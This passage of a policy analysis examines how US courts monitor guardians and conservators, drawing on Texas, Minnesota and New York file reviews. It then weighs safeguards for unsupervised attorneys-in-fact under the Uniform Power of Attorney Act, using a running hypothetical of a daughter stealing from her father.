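No published study appears to have measured whether visits reduce harm. The closest evidence comes from Nashville. Bryant reports that about 700 home visits there revealed insufficient care in nine cases, or 1.3 percent, and that 14 conservators lost their positions because of breaches of duty or other problems that reviewers identified. The people in these cases were probably better off for the visit. But 1.3 percent isn't the rate of poor care in Nashville, because the visits included both random cases and ones that had already worried somebody, and a visitor who spends an hour in a house can miss a lot.

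The Metropolitan Nashville Office of Internal Audit examined the programme in its *Audit of Office of Conservatorship Management* (2016) and found that all 49 care reviews it sampled had followed the conservatorship office's procedures. That is reassuring about the staff, but the auditors did not test whether people fared better after a visit. In *Guarding the Guardians* (2007), Karp and Wood studied four courts they had chosen for their good practices. They argue that a court must go beyond the paperwork and investigate how the person is living, and they describe how to do it, but they did not compare harm in those courts with harm elsewhere.

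The effect of visits is hard to measure because they also uncover harm. A court that starts visiting people may record more neglect than before, even if the visits prevent some. To get around this, a court could take a random sample of people, visit a randomly chosen half every year and follow its usual procedures for the rest. After three years, it could inspect everyone in the same way and compare the condition of the two groups.

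California lawmakers ordered a study of how effective the state's courts are in conservatorship cases, and the Judicial Council must report the results by January 1, 2027. According to CEJC's *Conservatorship Study*, the project includes a review of at least 2,000 case files. The files should show how often investigators made the required visits and what judges did with their reports, but will probably show much less about the people nobody visited.

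## Why monitoring often exists only on paper

State law can require accountings, reviews and visits while the courts carry out few of them. To find out what a court does, someone has to pull case files at random and look for dated evidence of each step. If Carol's accounting was due on 1 March, Walter's file should contain the accounting with its filing date, a note from whoever read it, and any questions they sent her. If she filed in June, the file should also contain a notice that the court sent in the spring. If nothing follows the accounting, the file shows that Carol filed it, but not that anyone read it.

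Asking judges and guardians what happens is much cheaper, and most of the national evidence comes from it. But people tend to describe the procedure they know about, which may not be what happened in a particular case.

### The first national look inside the files

Associated Press reporters made the first large attempt to examine guardianship files. For *Guardianship* (1987), they reviewed more than 2,200 cases picked at random from courts in all 50 states. They filled in a standard report on each case and analysed the results by computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards*.

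In 48 percent of the files, at least one annual accounting was missing. A file with one gap in six years counted the same as a file with no accountings at all, so this figure does not measure the share of accountings that guardians failed to file. The 13 percent of files that contained nothing dated after the guardian's appointment may be more worrying. Only 16 percent contained any report on how the person was living.

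Many courts had not noticed that reports were missing or that people under guardianship had died. In Ada County, Idaho, a clerk and a reporter pulled 12 guardianship files that held only the appointment orders, and the clerk found that all 12 people had died. In Spokane County, Washington, where interns were supposed to check the files, nine of 13 picked at random lacked financial reports or should have been closed because the person was dead. A probate commissioner in Phoenix received information on 60 guardianships a day and audited 12 cases a year. Officials in many counties did not know how many guardianships they had.

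The Associated Press nevertheless wrote that most guardianships were properly run. That may well have been true, since a daughter can take good care of her father without ever sending the court a form. But where the accountings were missing, neither the reporters nor the judges could have known whether the guardian was doing the job properly.

Karp and Wood (2007), in *Guardianship Monitoring*, credit the series with setting off almost two decades of reform, in which states rewrote their statutes and courts prepared training materials. Nearly every state now required guardians to file accounts, and in 2005 Karp and Wood surveyed people who worked with guardianship courts to find out whether anyone read them. Nearly 40 percent said that nobody but the guardian visited the person under guardianship, and 43 percent said that funding for monitoring was unavailable or clearly insufficient.

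### What judges and guardians say happens

The National Center for State Courts based its 2020 survey on the 2005 questionnaire. Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton (2021), in *Adult Guardianship Monitoring*, report that 79 percent of respondents said their court required annual accountings. Thirty-nine percent said nobody visited people under guardianship after a guardian was appointed, and only 11 percent said the court had enough money for monitoring.

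The 79 percent figure measures only a requirement, not whether guardians file or judges read the filings. In written comments, a respondent in California called the reviews "cursory", and another said that judges tended not to review accountings each year because they lacked the time. One court had only recently resumed requiring annual accountings, having stopped to save money. Sixteen percent of respondents did not know who reviewed the accountings.

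We can't treat these percentages as shares of American courts. People on guardianship mailing lists chose whether to answer, and nobody knows how many received the survey. Five states supplied about 40 percent of the 542 completed responses, while four states supplied none. The percentages are also shares of respondents, so ten people from one well-run court would count ten times. Robinson and colleagues found family guardians hard to reach and suspect that courts with stronger monitoring were more likely to be represented. If so, monitoring is generally weaker than these percentages indicate.

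Judges and court administrators described a much more active court than guardians did:

| What respondents said the court does | Guardians and programme managers | Judges and court administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a reminder after a missed deadline | 34% | 65% |
| Has an auditor or similar staff review accountings | 48% | 73% |
| Calls a habitually late guardian to a hearing | 49% | 86% |
| Removes a guardian for misconduct | 62% | 89% |
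| Sends nobody to visit | 36% | 40% |

Part of the gap arises because guardians don't see everything the court does. A guardian who files on time never receives a reminder or sees the court remove anyone, so she may not report either practice even if the court does both. But a judge, who knows what she does when staff bring her a late file, may not know about the files they never bring. Judges and guardians roughly agreed about visits, perhaps because a guardian who sees the person regularly would usually hear about a visitor.

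Judges and administrators viewed funding about as negatively as respondents overall. Among those who rated it, a little under 60 percent in either group considered it insufficient. Judges and administrators were more likely than all respondents to call funding sufficient (20 percent against 11 percent) and also more likely to call it unavailable or clearly insufficient (45 percent against 33 percent), mainly because fewer of them answered "don't know". The overall share calling funding unavailable or clearly insufficient fell from 43 percent in 2005 to 33 percent in 2020, but this is poor evidence that funding improved, because more than a third of the 2020 respondents did not know and the two surveys reached different people.

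### Texas goes through the files

Since 2019, the Texas Office of Court Administration, which supports the state's courts, has done what the surveys could not by sending staff to read every guardianship file in a county and list what is missing. They have now covered 249 of the state's 254 counties. The office's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives results for two counties that completed a first review that year and 22 that completed a second.

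| | First reviews | Follow-up reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 913 | 6,677 | 7,590 |
| Files that should be closed | 205 | 2,716 | 2,921 |
| Active cases | 708 | 3,961 | 4,669 |
| Active cases out of compliance | 176 (25%) | 1,393 (35%) | 1,569 (34%) |
| People found to have died | 28 | 446 | 474 |

A case is out of compliance if a required inventory, annual report or accounting is missing. The agency found 1,569 such cases, which is 21 percent of the 7,590 it reviewed and 34 percent of the active ones, though it describes the 34 percent as a share of all the cases it reviewed. The share of active cases is more useful, because nobody owes an annual report on a guardianship that should have ended.

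The 474 deaths deserve more attention than the agency gives them. A guardian's authority ends when the person dies, and the money then belongs to the estate. If a court does not know that Walter is dead, it has no reason to ask Carol for a final accounting, and she could keep paying herself from his account. Most of these guardians probably just failed to send a form. But a court that read each year's reports, or followed up on missing ones, should have learned of most of these deaths without the state's help.

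Nearly all the deaths were found in counties whose files the programme had already reviewed. Some of these people must have died since the first review. In other cases, the first review may have reported the death without the court closing the file. Two in five of the files in these counties needed closing at the second review.

That makes another of the agency's figures look doubtful. The agency asked seven counties what they had done in the 180 days after their first reviews. The five that replied reported that together they had carried out 94 percent of the recommended closures. The other two may well have done less. Closing a dead person's file is also one of the easiest recommendations to carry out, because no guardian has to produce anything.

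#### What it means to find no fraud

The first reviews in 2025 flagged nine concerns about people's wellbeing and no cases of fraud or exploitation. These results do not establish that guardians in those two counties were honest.

The fraud figure of zero covers only the 913 files in the first reviews. The agency published no fraud figures for the 6,677 files in the follow-up counties, which it chose because their problems were serious.

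The 913 files are also too few for a zero to mean much. The year before, reviewers flagged 11 cases of possible fraud in 6,038 files and corroborated one, according to the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Annual Report of the Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program*. At that rate, 913 files would produce between one and two flags on average, and none about one time in five.

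The biggest problem is that reviewers mainly look for missing documents. In the two counties, 43 percent of the annual accountings they looked for were missing, so they couldn't check those for suspicious payments. A quick reading of the rest would expose a clumsy guardian but not a careful one. Carol's accounting would pass because it balances to the dollar. Minnesota's much fuller audits raise concern about a loss in around one account in ten.

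The 11 flags from 2024 show some of what this kind of review can catch. One guardian had lent more than $130,000 of the person's money to co-guardians without the court's approval. Another had filed no accountings since 2020, and $72,819 from a legal settlement was unaccounted for. Texas has begun full financial audits, starting with Hays County, and plans to expand them. If the audits find more fraud, the increase will probably reflect closer checking rather than a decline in guardians' honesty.

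#### Did the follow-up counties improve?

The Texas Office of Court Administration says compliance scores in the follow-up counties rose by an average of 11 percent, which it calls "statistically and operationally significant". The trouble is that it chose the worst counties for follow-up, ranking them first by the number of cases that needed immediate attention, then by other problem cases, then by the share of cases out of compliance.

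Counties chosen for their poor results tend to look better at the next review even if nobody does anything. Suppose 30 percent of a county's cases are usually out of compliance, but reviewers first arrive after its only probate clerk has been ill for four months, and they find 40 percent. That result helps put the county on the list. Two years later the clerk is back, the figure is 30 percent again, and the programme appears to have cut noncompliance by ten points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To separate it from a real effect, Texas could have taken the 50 worst counties, sent reviewers back to a random half, and compared both halves a year later.

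Some of the improvement looks real. Bell County went from 272 cases out of compliance to 35, a fall too large to explain by one bad year. But Bell accounts for almost half of the total reduction in the ten most improved counties. Bowie County made the top ten by going from 132 to 128, so the other 12 counties must have improved very little or got worse. The programme may have helped a few counties a great deal and most hardly at all, which an average would not show.

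Even after the improvement, more than a third of active cases in these counties were out of compliance, and courts had resolved only 52 percent of the cases that reviewers had marked for immediate attention.

### When guardians ignore the deadline

The Texas figures show what is missing from the files but show little about how courts respond. *Guardianship of Adults* (2025), from the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, examined that response. The office, which evaluates state programmes for the legislature, looked at guardians who make personal decisions, such as where someone lives, not the conservators whose accounts Minnesota's auditors check. These guardians must report to the court every year on the person's wellbeing.

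Evaluators read the files of 62 cases, which contained 260 reports. Guardians had filed 74 of them, or about 30 percent, by the due date, and in half of the cases they had never filed one on time. The courts allow 30 days' grace, and 55 percent of the reports had arrived by the end of that period. The latest report arrived 785 days after it was due.

Minnesota law requires the court to order a guardian to appear and explain once a report is 60 days late. Fifty reports were at least that late, and the courts issued the order for eight. Court staff never contacted the guardian about 25 reports that were more than a month late. Only one guardian in the 62 cases lost the position because of poor performance.

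In one case the court did nearly everything the law provides for. The guardian's report was due in September 2023. The court sent a notice in November and later ordered the guardian to a hearing. The guardian attended but filed nothing, then missed the next two hearings, and in March 2024 the judge issued an arrest warrant. By February 2025 nobody had arrested the guardian, the report was 17 months late, and the same person was still the sole guardian.

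Sixty-two cases are too few for precise statewide percentages, and a late report does not mean that a guardian is neglecting anyone. But the 60-day rule leaves the court no discretion, so eight orders out of 50 is a failure to follow the law. A court could detect this failure itself with a list of due dates.

### New York's examiners fall years behind

New York's court examiners, the lawyers who check guardians' annual reports, have heavy caseloads. According to the news organization ProPublica, New York City had 157 examiners for 17,411 people under guardianship, or about 111 people each. Roughly a dozen judges supervised all of these cases, or more than 1,400 people each.

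Examiners earn a few hundred dollars per case each year, and their pay had not changed for 14 years before a small rise in 2019. Lawyers told ProPublica that the work was not worth the effort. According to Hurme and Robinson, an examiner in principle has 30 days to audit a report, but ProPublica found that examiners had no deadline comparable to guardians' May filing deadline, and reviews could take years.

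The delay matters because an audit is most useful while there is still money to protect. If Carol takes $6,000 in cash each year and the examiner is four years behind, Walter will have lost $24,000 before anyone asks about the first withdrawal. By then, the neighbour she claims to have paid may have moved away, making her claim harder to check.

Many guardians were late as well. Newsday reports on a review of guardianship files in 14 New York counties by Jean Callahan and Raquel Romanick of Hunter College. Guardians must file a first report within 90 days of their appointment. On average they were 111 days late in Nassau County and 162 days late in Suffolk County. The researchers found no accounting at all in 22 percent of the files in Nassau and 29 percent in Suffolk. They could see only unsealed files, so the figures may not hold for sealed ones.

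More examiners would not have solved everything, because judges still decide whether to act on the findings, as in Minnesota's audit programme. In August 2024, ProPublica described a guardian who controlled the money and health care of more than 100 people over a decade. Examiners or others had warned that she was using her appointments for profit, but judges had played down or overruled their concerns.

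Officials have known about these weaknesses since at least 2004, when a Queens grand jury examined the case of a lawyer who had stolen $2.1 million from 17 people under guardianship. According to Karp and Wood, the grand jury found that guardians often ignored even basic reporting requirements and that independent audits were rare.

### Why courts fall behind

#### Nobody budgets for it

Minnesota's legislature gives the courts no money specifically for guardianship, and the courts do not track what they spend on it. At evaluators' request, court administrators estimated that the complaint process, the teams that review reports and the management of a federal grant cost about $2.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year. That is about 0.6 percent of the more than $470 million the court system received from the state that year. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because the estimate leaves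 out judges' time and much routine clerical work.

When monitoring has no budget line of its own, a court can cut it without anyone recording the change. After New York reduced its court funding in 2011, the courts laid off more than 400 people, including clerks who passed examiners' reports to judges, though the law still required the reports. Lawyers complain the same week a court stops holding hearings, but people under guardianship, who lose protection when a court stops reading accountings, are the least likely to notice.

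Responsibility for monitoring is also in dispute. In their reply to the evaluation, Minnesota's chief justice and court administrator agreed with many of the findings but said that some of the oversight was not the courts' job without further direction in state law, and that some recommendations would need more money. One court employee told evaluators that it was not the courts' duty "to go look for issues". But a court has a continuing duty to protect a person under guardianship, so it cannot simply wait for others to raise issues, as it can in an ordinary lawsuit.

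New York's legislature and governor have also been slow to fund guardianship. A coalition of nonprofits asked for $15 million a year for guardianship services, and a committee advising the courts proposed a $72 million public agency. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the state was budgeting $1 million, for a telephone hotline, when the governor's advisers recommended reform and more oversight.

#### The statistics reward the wrong work

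When administrators judge a court by how fast it closes cases, spending an hour deciding a new petition improves the court's published figures, but spending it on Walter's accounting does not.

Reviewers in Texas also found the opposite problem. Nearly two in five of the files they read were still open when they should have been closed. A clerk working from such a list spends time sending reminders to guardians of people who have died, which leaves less time for the cases of people who are still alive. The extra files also make the court's record look better, because the same 1,569 problem cases appear to be a fifth of the caseload instead of a third.

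#### Courts don't know whom they are supervising

The Minnesota courts could not give evaluators a reliable list of the state's guardians or of the people under guardianship. When reporting rules changed, the courts tried to notify guardians by post and found that they had the wrong address for hundreds of them. Some files name a guardianship company but not the employee responsible for the person.

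The 2020 survey suggests that such gaps are common. Only 67 percent of the judges and administrators said their court's data showed whether guardians' reports had arrived, 53 percent said it included dates of death, and 27 percent complaints. Technology has helped with deadlines. 81 percent said their systems could identify late filings, and the figure for all respondents rose from about a third in 2005 to 42 percent. But a system can flag a late report only if someone has entered the case correctly.

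Poor data also leads judges to appoint people they might otherwise reject. In the Minnesota evaluation, 54 percent of responding judges and referees said they rarely or never learned before an appointment whether another court had removed the proposed guardian for misconduct.

#### There may be nobody else

A court's strongest threat against a guardian is removal, but the threat is weak if no replacement is available. People in Minnesota's guardianship system told the state's Office of the Legislative Auditor that professional guardians were hard to find because the pay was low. Some also blamed a 2024 law that made guardians liable for harm caused by gross negligence or by reckless or wilful misconduct. One professional had stopped taking new cases because of it. Several other states have similar laws, so guardians may be overestimating the risk, but their fear still reduces the supply of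 guardians.

In New York, the attorney general found that Integral Guardianship Services, a large nonprofit guardian, had improperly lent its top officials hundreds of thousands of dollars. Integral agreed to reforms and repaid the loans, then shut down a few years later, leaving hundreds of people without a guardian. Private lawyers and other groups took them on, including New York Guardianship Services, which Integral's former director of judicial compliance had helped found. ProPublica later investigated that group for neglecting its clients.

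Better funding would ease most of these problems, though money alone may not be enough. In 2024, Texas reviewers found 9 percent of cases out of compliance in probate courts that are legally required to employ an auditor and an investigator, compared with 28 percent in county courts without such staff. In 2025, however, they reviewed only one court of each type, and the probate court had 26 percent of cases out of compliance, slightly more than the county court. With so few courts reviewed, it is hard to tell how much compliance depends on the staff and how much on who runs the court.

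### The false assurance of an unread report

New York Guardianship Services placed an elderly woman in a house with rats, bedbugs and often no heat, and took $450 a month from her small income as its fee. In its reports to the court, the company called her living situation "appropriate", although its own records showed that she had complained repeatedly. ProPublica found that her file lacked examiners' reviews for four years. After the story appeared, a judge ordered the company to repay $5,400, about a year's fees.

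An examiner who had read those reports promptly might still have learned nothing, because the company had written that all was well. New York's examiners focus on financial paperwork and rarely meet the person under guardianship.

Minnesota's courts rely on the guardian's word in much the same way. Staff pass a wellbeing report to a judge if, for example, the guardian admits to being in touch with the person less than once a month or says the person received no medical care that year, so a negligent guardian can avoid this scrutiny by writing something else. Many guardians write almost nothing. Evaluators found reports that described a person's condition as "No changes" or "happy", and only 12 percent of judges and referees said the reports always gave them enough information to judge whether someone was getting adequate medical care. One said the main value of a report was that the guardian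 had managed to file it: "That way you at least know people are still alive." A former guardian told evaluators that over time she had realised "how easily I could manipulate my reporting".

An unread or empty report can do more harm than no report if other people rely on it. Suppose that with no court involved, there is a 40 percent chance in a given year that Walter's brother would ask to see the bank statements and notice the cash withdrawals. Once a judge has appointed Carol, the brother assumes that the court is checking, and the chance falls to 10 percent. If the court reads one accounting in 20 closely enough to notice the withdrawals, the chance that either the brother or the court notices them is about 15 percent, so Walter is less safe than he was without the court. The court would have to catch the problem in one accounting out of three to bring the chance back to 40 percent.

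These numbers are invented, and none of the file reviews measured how relatives behave. But the courts' part of the problem is real. One Minnesota judge told evaluators that the court assumes "everything is fine" unless it learns otherwise. If Carol's family also assumes that the court is doing its job, nobody is checking on her.

Courts should still ask for accountings they have no time to read. Carol may not know that nobody will read hers, and preparing it may keep her honest or at least make her save the receipts. A false accounting is also useful evidence later, because it is much harder to explain away than a poor memory. But it is a mistake to let the family believe that someone has checked it. A court could easily avoid this by telling relatives, when it appoints a guardian, how often it audits accountings and whether anyone will visit. Walter's brother would then know whether he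 needed to ask for the bank statements himself.

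## Checking an attorney-in-fact when no court is watching

If Walter signed a power of attorney, no court is monitoring Carol, so his brother or someone else has to ask for her records. The law determines whose request she must answer. Most of the rules below come from the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006. Oklahoma's version, the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act 2021*, has sections on disclosing transactions and on asking a court to review the attorney-in-fact's conduct.

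### Who can demand the records

Carol must keep a record of the money she receives and spends for Walter and of every other transaction she makes for him, but she doesn't have to send it to anyone unless someone with the right to see it asks. She then has 30 days to hand it over, plus another 30 if she explains in writing why she needs them. Some states set their own deadlines. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) cites 21 days in Illinois and 60 in Indiana. Whitton was the uniform act's official reporter, so when she defends it she is partly defending her own work.

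Far fewer people can demand the records than can ask a court to review what Carol has done:

| Person | Can demand the records from Carol | Can ask a court to review her conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Walter | Yes | Yes |
| A guardian or other fiduciary acting for Walter | Yes | Yes |
| A public agency with authority to protect him, such as adult protective services | Yes | Yes |
| Walter's executor, after his death | Yes | Not listed separately |
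| Whoever makes his health care decisions | No | Yes |
| His spouse, parents and descendants | No | Yes |
| Anyone who would inherit if he died without a will | No | Yes |
| Anyone he has named to receive money or property at his death | No | Yes |
| His caregiver, or anyone else who shows enough interest in his welfare | No | Yes |
| Anyone asked to accept the document, such as a bank | No | Yes |

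NCCUSL kept the list of people who can request records short to protect Walter's privacy, reasoning that a principal who still has capacity should decide who sees his finances. To compensate, it made the list of people who can petition for court review long. The official comment acknowledges that a petition may often be "the only means to detect and stop agent abuse of an incapacitated principal".

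Walter's brother may have to petition the court to get the records he needs to judge whether a petition is worth bringing. He isn't a descendant, and if Carol is an only child, he isn't next in line to inherit either. He would have to show the judge that he has enough interest in Walter's welfare, which a brother who visits every week probably can. He could also simply phone adult protective services to report his suspicion. The agency can demand the records itself if it decides the suspicion is worth pursuing.

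If Walter asks the judge to dismiss a petition, she must do so unless she finds that he lacks the capacity to revoke the power of attorney or Carol's authority. The rule protects a competent man from relatives who dislike how he lets his daughter spend his money. When Whitton wrote, some states restricted petitions further. California and Washington let the principal bar particular people from petitioning, and Pennsylvania and Vermont allowed petitions only from the principal and a public agency or official.

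### Powers that Walter must grant expressly

Carol can make gifts, change who inherits an account, create or change a living trust, give up Walter's right to a survivor's pension, or hand her powers to someone else only if Walter expressly allows it. A general grant of authority, however broad, isn't enough. In states that keep an optional clause of the act, the same rule applies to refusing an inheritance on his behalf. The model form has a separate line to initial for each of these powers, below a warning that they could significantly reduce his property.

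If Walter initials the line for gifts and adds nothing, Carol can give each recipient up to the annual federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. There is no overall cap, so Carol, her husband and two children could receive $76,000 in a single year, more than a third of Walter's savings. The gifts would still have to fit his known objectives or, if Carol doesn't know them, his best interest, judged by such things as his future needs and past giving. Walter has only ever given $50 a month to his church, so gifts this large would almost certainly breach her duty, but somebody would have to find out and object. A separate power over "personal and family maintenance" lets an attorney-in-fact make some payments for relatives without an express power to make gifts, and the gift limit doesn't apply to those payments.

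Express grants make the signer stop and think, which is probably their main value. They protect him less once he has initialed the line. Whitton gives the example of a mother who holds accounts jointly with her four children and lets the eldest change the survivorship rights, expecting her to do so only if a child dies or another bank offers a better rate. After the mother loses capacity, the eldest cuts out a sister she has quarrelled with. The daughter had authority to make the change, but she misused it by going against her mother's wishes, and her mother can no longer say what those were.

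### Carol's three thefts again

Suppose Carol, now acting under a power of attorney, commits the same thefts as in the worked accounting: the $15,000 credit union account, the $2,000 overcharge by her husband's building firm and the $6,000 in cash for "care".

To hide the credit union account as guardian, Carol had to leave it out of a sworn or official inventory, but she files no inventory as attorney-in-fact. Walter might notice that the statements have stopped coming. His brother might remember the account but has no right to ask the credit union about it. Carol's own records should show the transfer, but a daughter who has stolen $15,000 is unlikely to record it.

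Walter is best placed to notice the repair bill, since he lives in the house and can see how little work the builders did. A neighbour who had a similar job done might also question it. Carol didn't automatically breach her duty by hiring her husband, because the act lets her benefit from a transaction if she acts with care and in Walter's best interest. So whoever objects has to show that $3,500 was too much, which may mean paying another builder for an opinion.

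The cash would puzzle anyone who visits often enough to know that no extra carer comes. If adult protective services asked for the records, Carol would have to give some explanation of where $500 a month went. She could stall for the full 60 days and take another $1,000 in the meantime.

Litigating over a power of attorney is also expensive. *Restraining the Unsupervised Fiduciary*, an article on South Dakota's law, says it costs at least as much as a contested guardianship. If the brother's lawyer charges $300 an hour and the case takes 30 hours, it will cost $9,000. The credit union theft is the only one of the three worth more than that, and it is the one he is least able to prove in advance.

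Any money the brother recovers goes to Walter, and Carol may well inherit what is left. If she has broken the act, she must restore what Walter lost and repay any legal fees she took from his money to defend herself. The act does not provide for repayment of the brother's fees, although other state law may. He could therefore spend $9,000 to recover $23,000 for Walter, only for Carol to inherit the money she took. He might still do it because Walter needs the money for his care, but the check then depends more on his affection for Walter than on self-interest.

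### Why the check weakens when Walter loses capacity

The common law had a good reason for ending a power of attorney when the principal lost capacity. Boxx (2001) explains in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships* that lawyers assumed an attorney-in-fact acted at the principal's direction and could be dismissed at any time. A principal who has lost capacity can do neither. Durable powers removed the automatic ending, but most states put no other supervisor in the principal's place. A trustee answers to the beneficiaries and a guardian to the court, but an attorney-in-fact still answers to the principal, even when the principal can no longer supervise her.

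Walter loses the ability to check on Carol gradually. At 72, he reads his bank statements, asks her about a $500 withdrawal and can revoke her authority if he dislikes the answer. At 79, he may still look at the statements but accept whatever she tells him. By 81, he still has the right to demand her records, but he is unlikely to think of it and may not understand them if she hands them over.

Once Walter loses capacity, other people can in principle take over checking on Carol, since he can no longer have their petitions dismissed. But no one records the date he lost capacity, so nobody tells his brother when to step in. There may also be a year or two when Walter's condition is unclear. If his brother petitions then, Carol can encourage Walter to ask for a dismissal. The judge then has to hold much the same hearing that people sign powers of attorney to avoid, deciding whether Walter still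 has capacity before looking at what Carol did with the money.

Once Walter's incapacity is obvious, someone nearby still has to care enough to petition the court. Whitton says almost any concerned person is allowed to petition because many victims are isolated. But that right doesn't help Walter if nobody visits him, and Carol may control who visits. She is also likely to be the main witness to what he wanted. If she tells the judge that he always meant her to have the credit union money, he may be unable to contradict her.

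### What Walter can write into the document

Walter can add safeguards while he is well. The model form has a few blank lines for "special instructions" but no space for naming someone to monitor Carol, so he has to think of adding a monitor himself or use a lawyer who does.

#### Yearly accounts to someone he names

Walter could require Carol to send his brother an account every January, with the bank statements. It is better to start right away than to wait until Walter loses capacity, because then nobody has to decide when he has lost it. Better Health While Aging, a website for older adults and their families, suggests accounts to a third party in its drafting advice as a way to reduce family conflict.

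A brother may be better at checking these accounts than a court auditor. He remembers the credit union, knows that Carol's husband owns the building firm, and has been in the house on afternoons when no carer came. He might spot all three thefts quickly because he already knows these facts, which an auditor would have to discover.

Preparing the account takes Carol a few hours, reading it takes the brother an evening, and Walter gives up some privacy. The check fails if the brother stops reading, falls ill or dies before Walter, all of which are likely enough when he is about Walter's age. It also fails if Carol stops sending the account and he is too embarrassed to ask for it. Walter should therefore name a replacement reader and make clear that a missing account is a reason to act. As Whitton notes, he can also let the reader revoke Carol's authority or choose her successor. The reader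 could then act without a judge, but a brother who has fallen out with Carol could misuse that power. If he dismisses her and nobody is ready to take over, the carers go unpaid.

Whitton doubts that many people can use this safeguard. She argues that most principals struggle to find one trustworthy person, and that anyone fit to be the monitor would probably be their first choice as attorney-in-fact. This is a serious problem for someone with only one reliable relative, but the two jobs are different. An 83-year-old brother who lives four hours away would be a poor choice to pay Walter's bills every week, though he could easily read twelve bank statements a year.

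#### Two people who must act together

Walter could appoint Carol and her cousin as joint attorneys-in-fact, but he has to state that they must act together. Otherwise, the act lets each of them act alone, so two people could empty his account instead of one.

In its comment, NCCUSL discourages joint appointments even when the signer words them correctly. Both people have to approve every payment, which is slow if they live far apart, and businesses may want proof that they agreed. If they cannot agree on selling the house, one of them may have to ask a court for a guardian. Requiring a second signature only for large payments avoids most of this inconvenience. With a threshold of $1,000, the cousin would have to approve the $3,500 repair bill and the $15,000 transfer. Carol could still make her $500 withdrawals without approval, and she could get around the threshold for the repair bill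 by asking her husband to split it into four bills of less than $1,000 each.

Requiring a second signature also does little to protect Walter if the cousin signs whatever Carol puts in front of her. The act doesn't oblige either of them to monitor the other. But if the cousin actually knows that Carol is stealing, she must tell Walter or, once he lacks capacity, take reasonable steps to protect him. If she does nothing, she is liable for the foreseeable losses she could have prevented. This gives her some reason to report a theft she knows about, but also some reason not to check for one, because the duty applies only if she actually knows.

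#### Limits on gifts

Leaving out the gift power may hurt Walter later, because giving property away can help a person qualify for Medicaid or, in a large estate, reduce tax. Without the power, Carol might have to ask a court for permission to make gifts or to appoint a guardian. As a middle course, Walter could allow gifts only to named people and up to a fixed yearly total. This would cap his total giving, which the act's limit per recipient does not do.

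None of this would have stopped Carol's thefts, because she recorded the money as spending on repairs and care or didn't record it at all. A limit on gifts mainly restrains a relative who wants to follow the rules, or who has persuaded herself that Walter would have wanted her to have the money.

#### A bond

Walter could also require Carol to buy a surety bond, which would cost about $1,120 a year at the rate used earlier for a guardian. If an insurer refuses to cover her, he will find out while he can still choose someone else. Boxx found that Tennessee let an incapacitated principal's next of kin ask a court to require a bond later, but by then Carol may already have spent the money.

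No court collects the bond or notices when it lapses, so Carol could show Walter the policy when he is 73 and let it expire when he is 80. Even if she keeps paying, the bond is no use until somebody discovers a theft. A bond makes most sense alongside yearly accounts, because the person who reads the accounts can also check that the premium has left Walter's bank.

#### When Carol's authority begins

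A springing power gives Carol no authority over Walter's money while he is well. *Springing Powers of Attorney* (2015) defends this arrangement because it preserves the signer's control until he needs help and because people are more willing to sign such a document.

Whitton prefers immediate authority, partly because it allows a trial period. Walter can let Carol pay the bills for a year, see how she does and appoint someone else if he is unhappy. With a springing power, he can never watch her do the job. A trial will show whether Carol is careless, disorganised or inclined to ignore his wishes. It is a weaker test of honesty, since a dishonest daughter has good reason to behave while he is watching. Whitton's advice seems right for someone who doubts a relative's competence, but someone who worries more about temptation may reasonably prefer a springing power.

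### Should the law add supervision?

Few signers will include any of these safeguards, so several scholars have asked whether the law should supply them. *It's Not Ok, Boomer*, a law review article written since the pandemic, criticises the academic debate for becoming a polarised choice between leaving powers of attorney unsupervised and imposing heavy oversight.

The first national proposal for a durable power included supervision. Boxx describes a model act of 1964 that required the principal to sign before a judge, who approved the document. The document had to list the principal's income and property, a clerk had to file it, and only people with small estates could use it. Most states that adopted the model set the limit on property between $3,000 and $60,000. Walter's savings would have been far over the limit, even after adjusting for inflation. The commissioners dropped these restrictions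 in their later acts, and the durable power spread to every state.

In *Financial Abuse of the Elderly* (2003), Dessin suggested restoring some of the court's role by having an attorney-in-fact register with a court, file periodic accounts once the principal loses capacity, and file a final account after the principal dies.

Whitton raises several objections. A court can't judge Carol's accounts without a full list of what Walter owned at the start, so he would have to reveal to a court what he doesn't even have to tell his daughter, and perhaps pay someone to prepare the list. If the accounts start when he becomes incapacitated, somebody has to decide when that happened, which could bring on the court case he was trying to avoid. Courts are already short of staff. And a thief may not register, in which case she will be caught only if someone close to Walter tells the court.

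Boxx had reached a similar view two years before Dessin's proposal. She accepts that oversight is the reform most likely to prevent abuse, but thinks that thorough monitoring would turn the power of attorney into a "de facto guardianship", with the expense and intrusion that led people to want an alternative. She thinks the law should spell out the attorney-in-fact's duties more clearly, so that an honest one knows what to do and a judge can recognise a breach. This would help many confused relatives, but would do little about Carol, who knows she shouldn't take the credit union money.

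Two states had tried milder forms of supervision by the time Whitton wrote. North Carolina required the attorney-in-fact of an incapacitated principal to register the power of attorney. The attorney-in-fact also had to file an inventory and yearly accounts with the court, unless the document waived them. These filings had to cover only property in the attorney-in-fact's hands, and Whitton points out that little prevented an abusive one from underreporting it or filing nothing. Boxx adds that the accounts were only as useful as the court's review of them. She quotes a survey respondent: "mandating accounting solves nothing if the courts are too overwhelmed to do anything."

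Utah relied on families instead. An attorney-in-fact who decided that the principal had lost capacity had to notify everyone with an interest in his affairs. Any of them could then request a copy of the document and a yearly account, though here too the document could waive the account. This avoided a court hearing on capacity, but it left the decision to the attorney-in-fact, who had the most reason to avoid scrutiny. Carol could avoid giving notice by maintaining that her father was just a little forgetful.

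Whitton's objections to filing accounts with courts are sound. Judges who don't read the accounts they already receive from guardians are unlikely to read many more from attorneys-in-fact, and Walter's brother might watch less closely if he believed a judge was reading them. Her objections are weaker against requiring the attorney-in-fact to send a relative a yearly account from the day the power takes effect, unless the signer opts out. No one would have to determine when Walter became incapacitated, no clerk would have to file anything, and a signer who valued his privacy could cross out the clause. This requirement still wouldn't protect people with no suitable relative, and some printed forms would probably opt everyone out by default.

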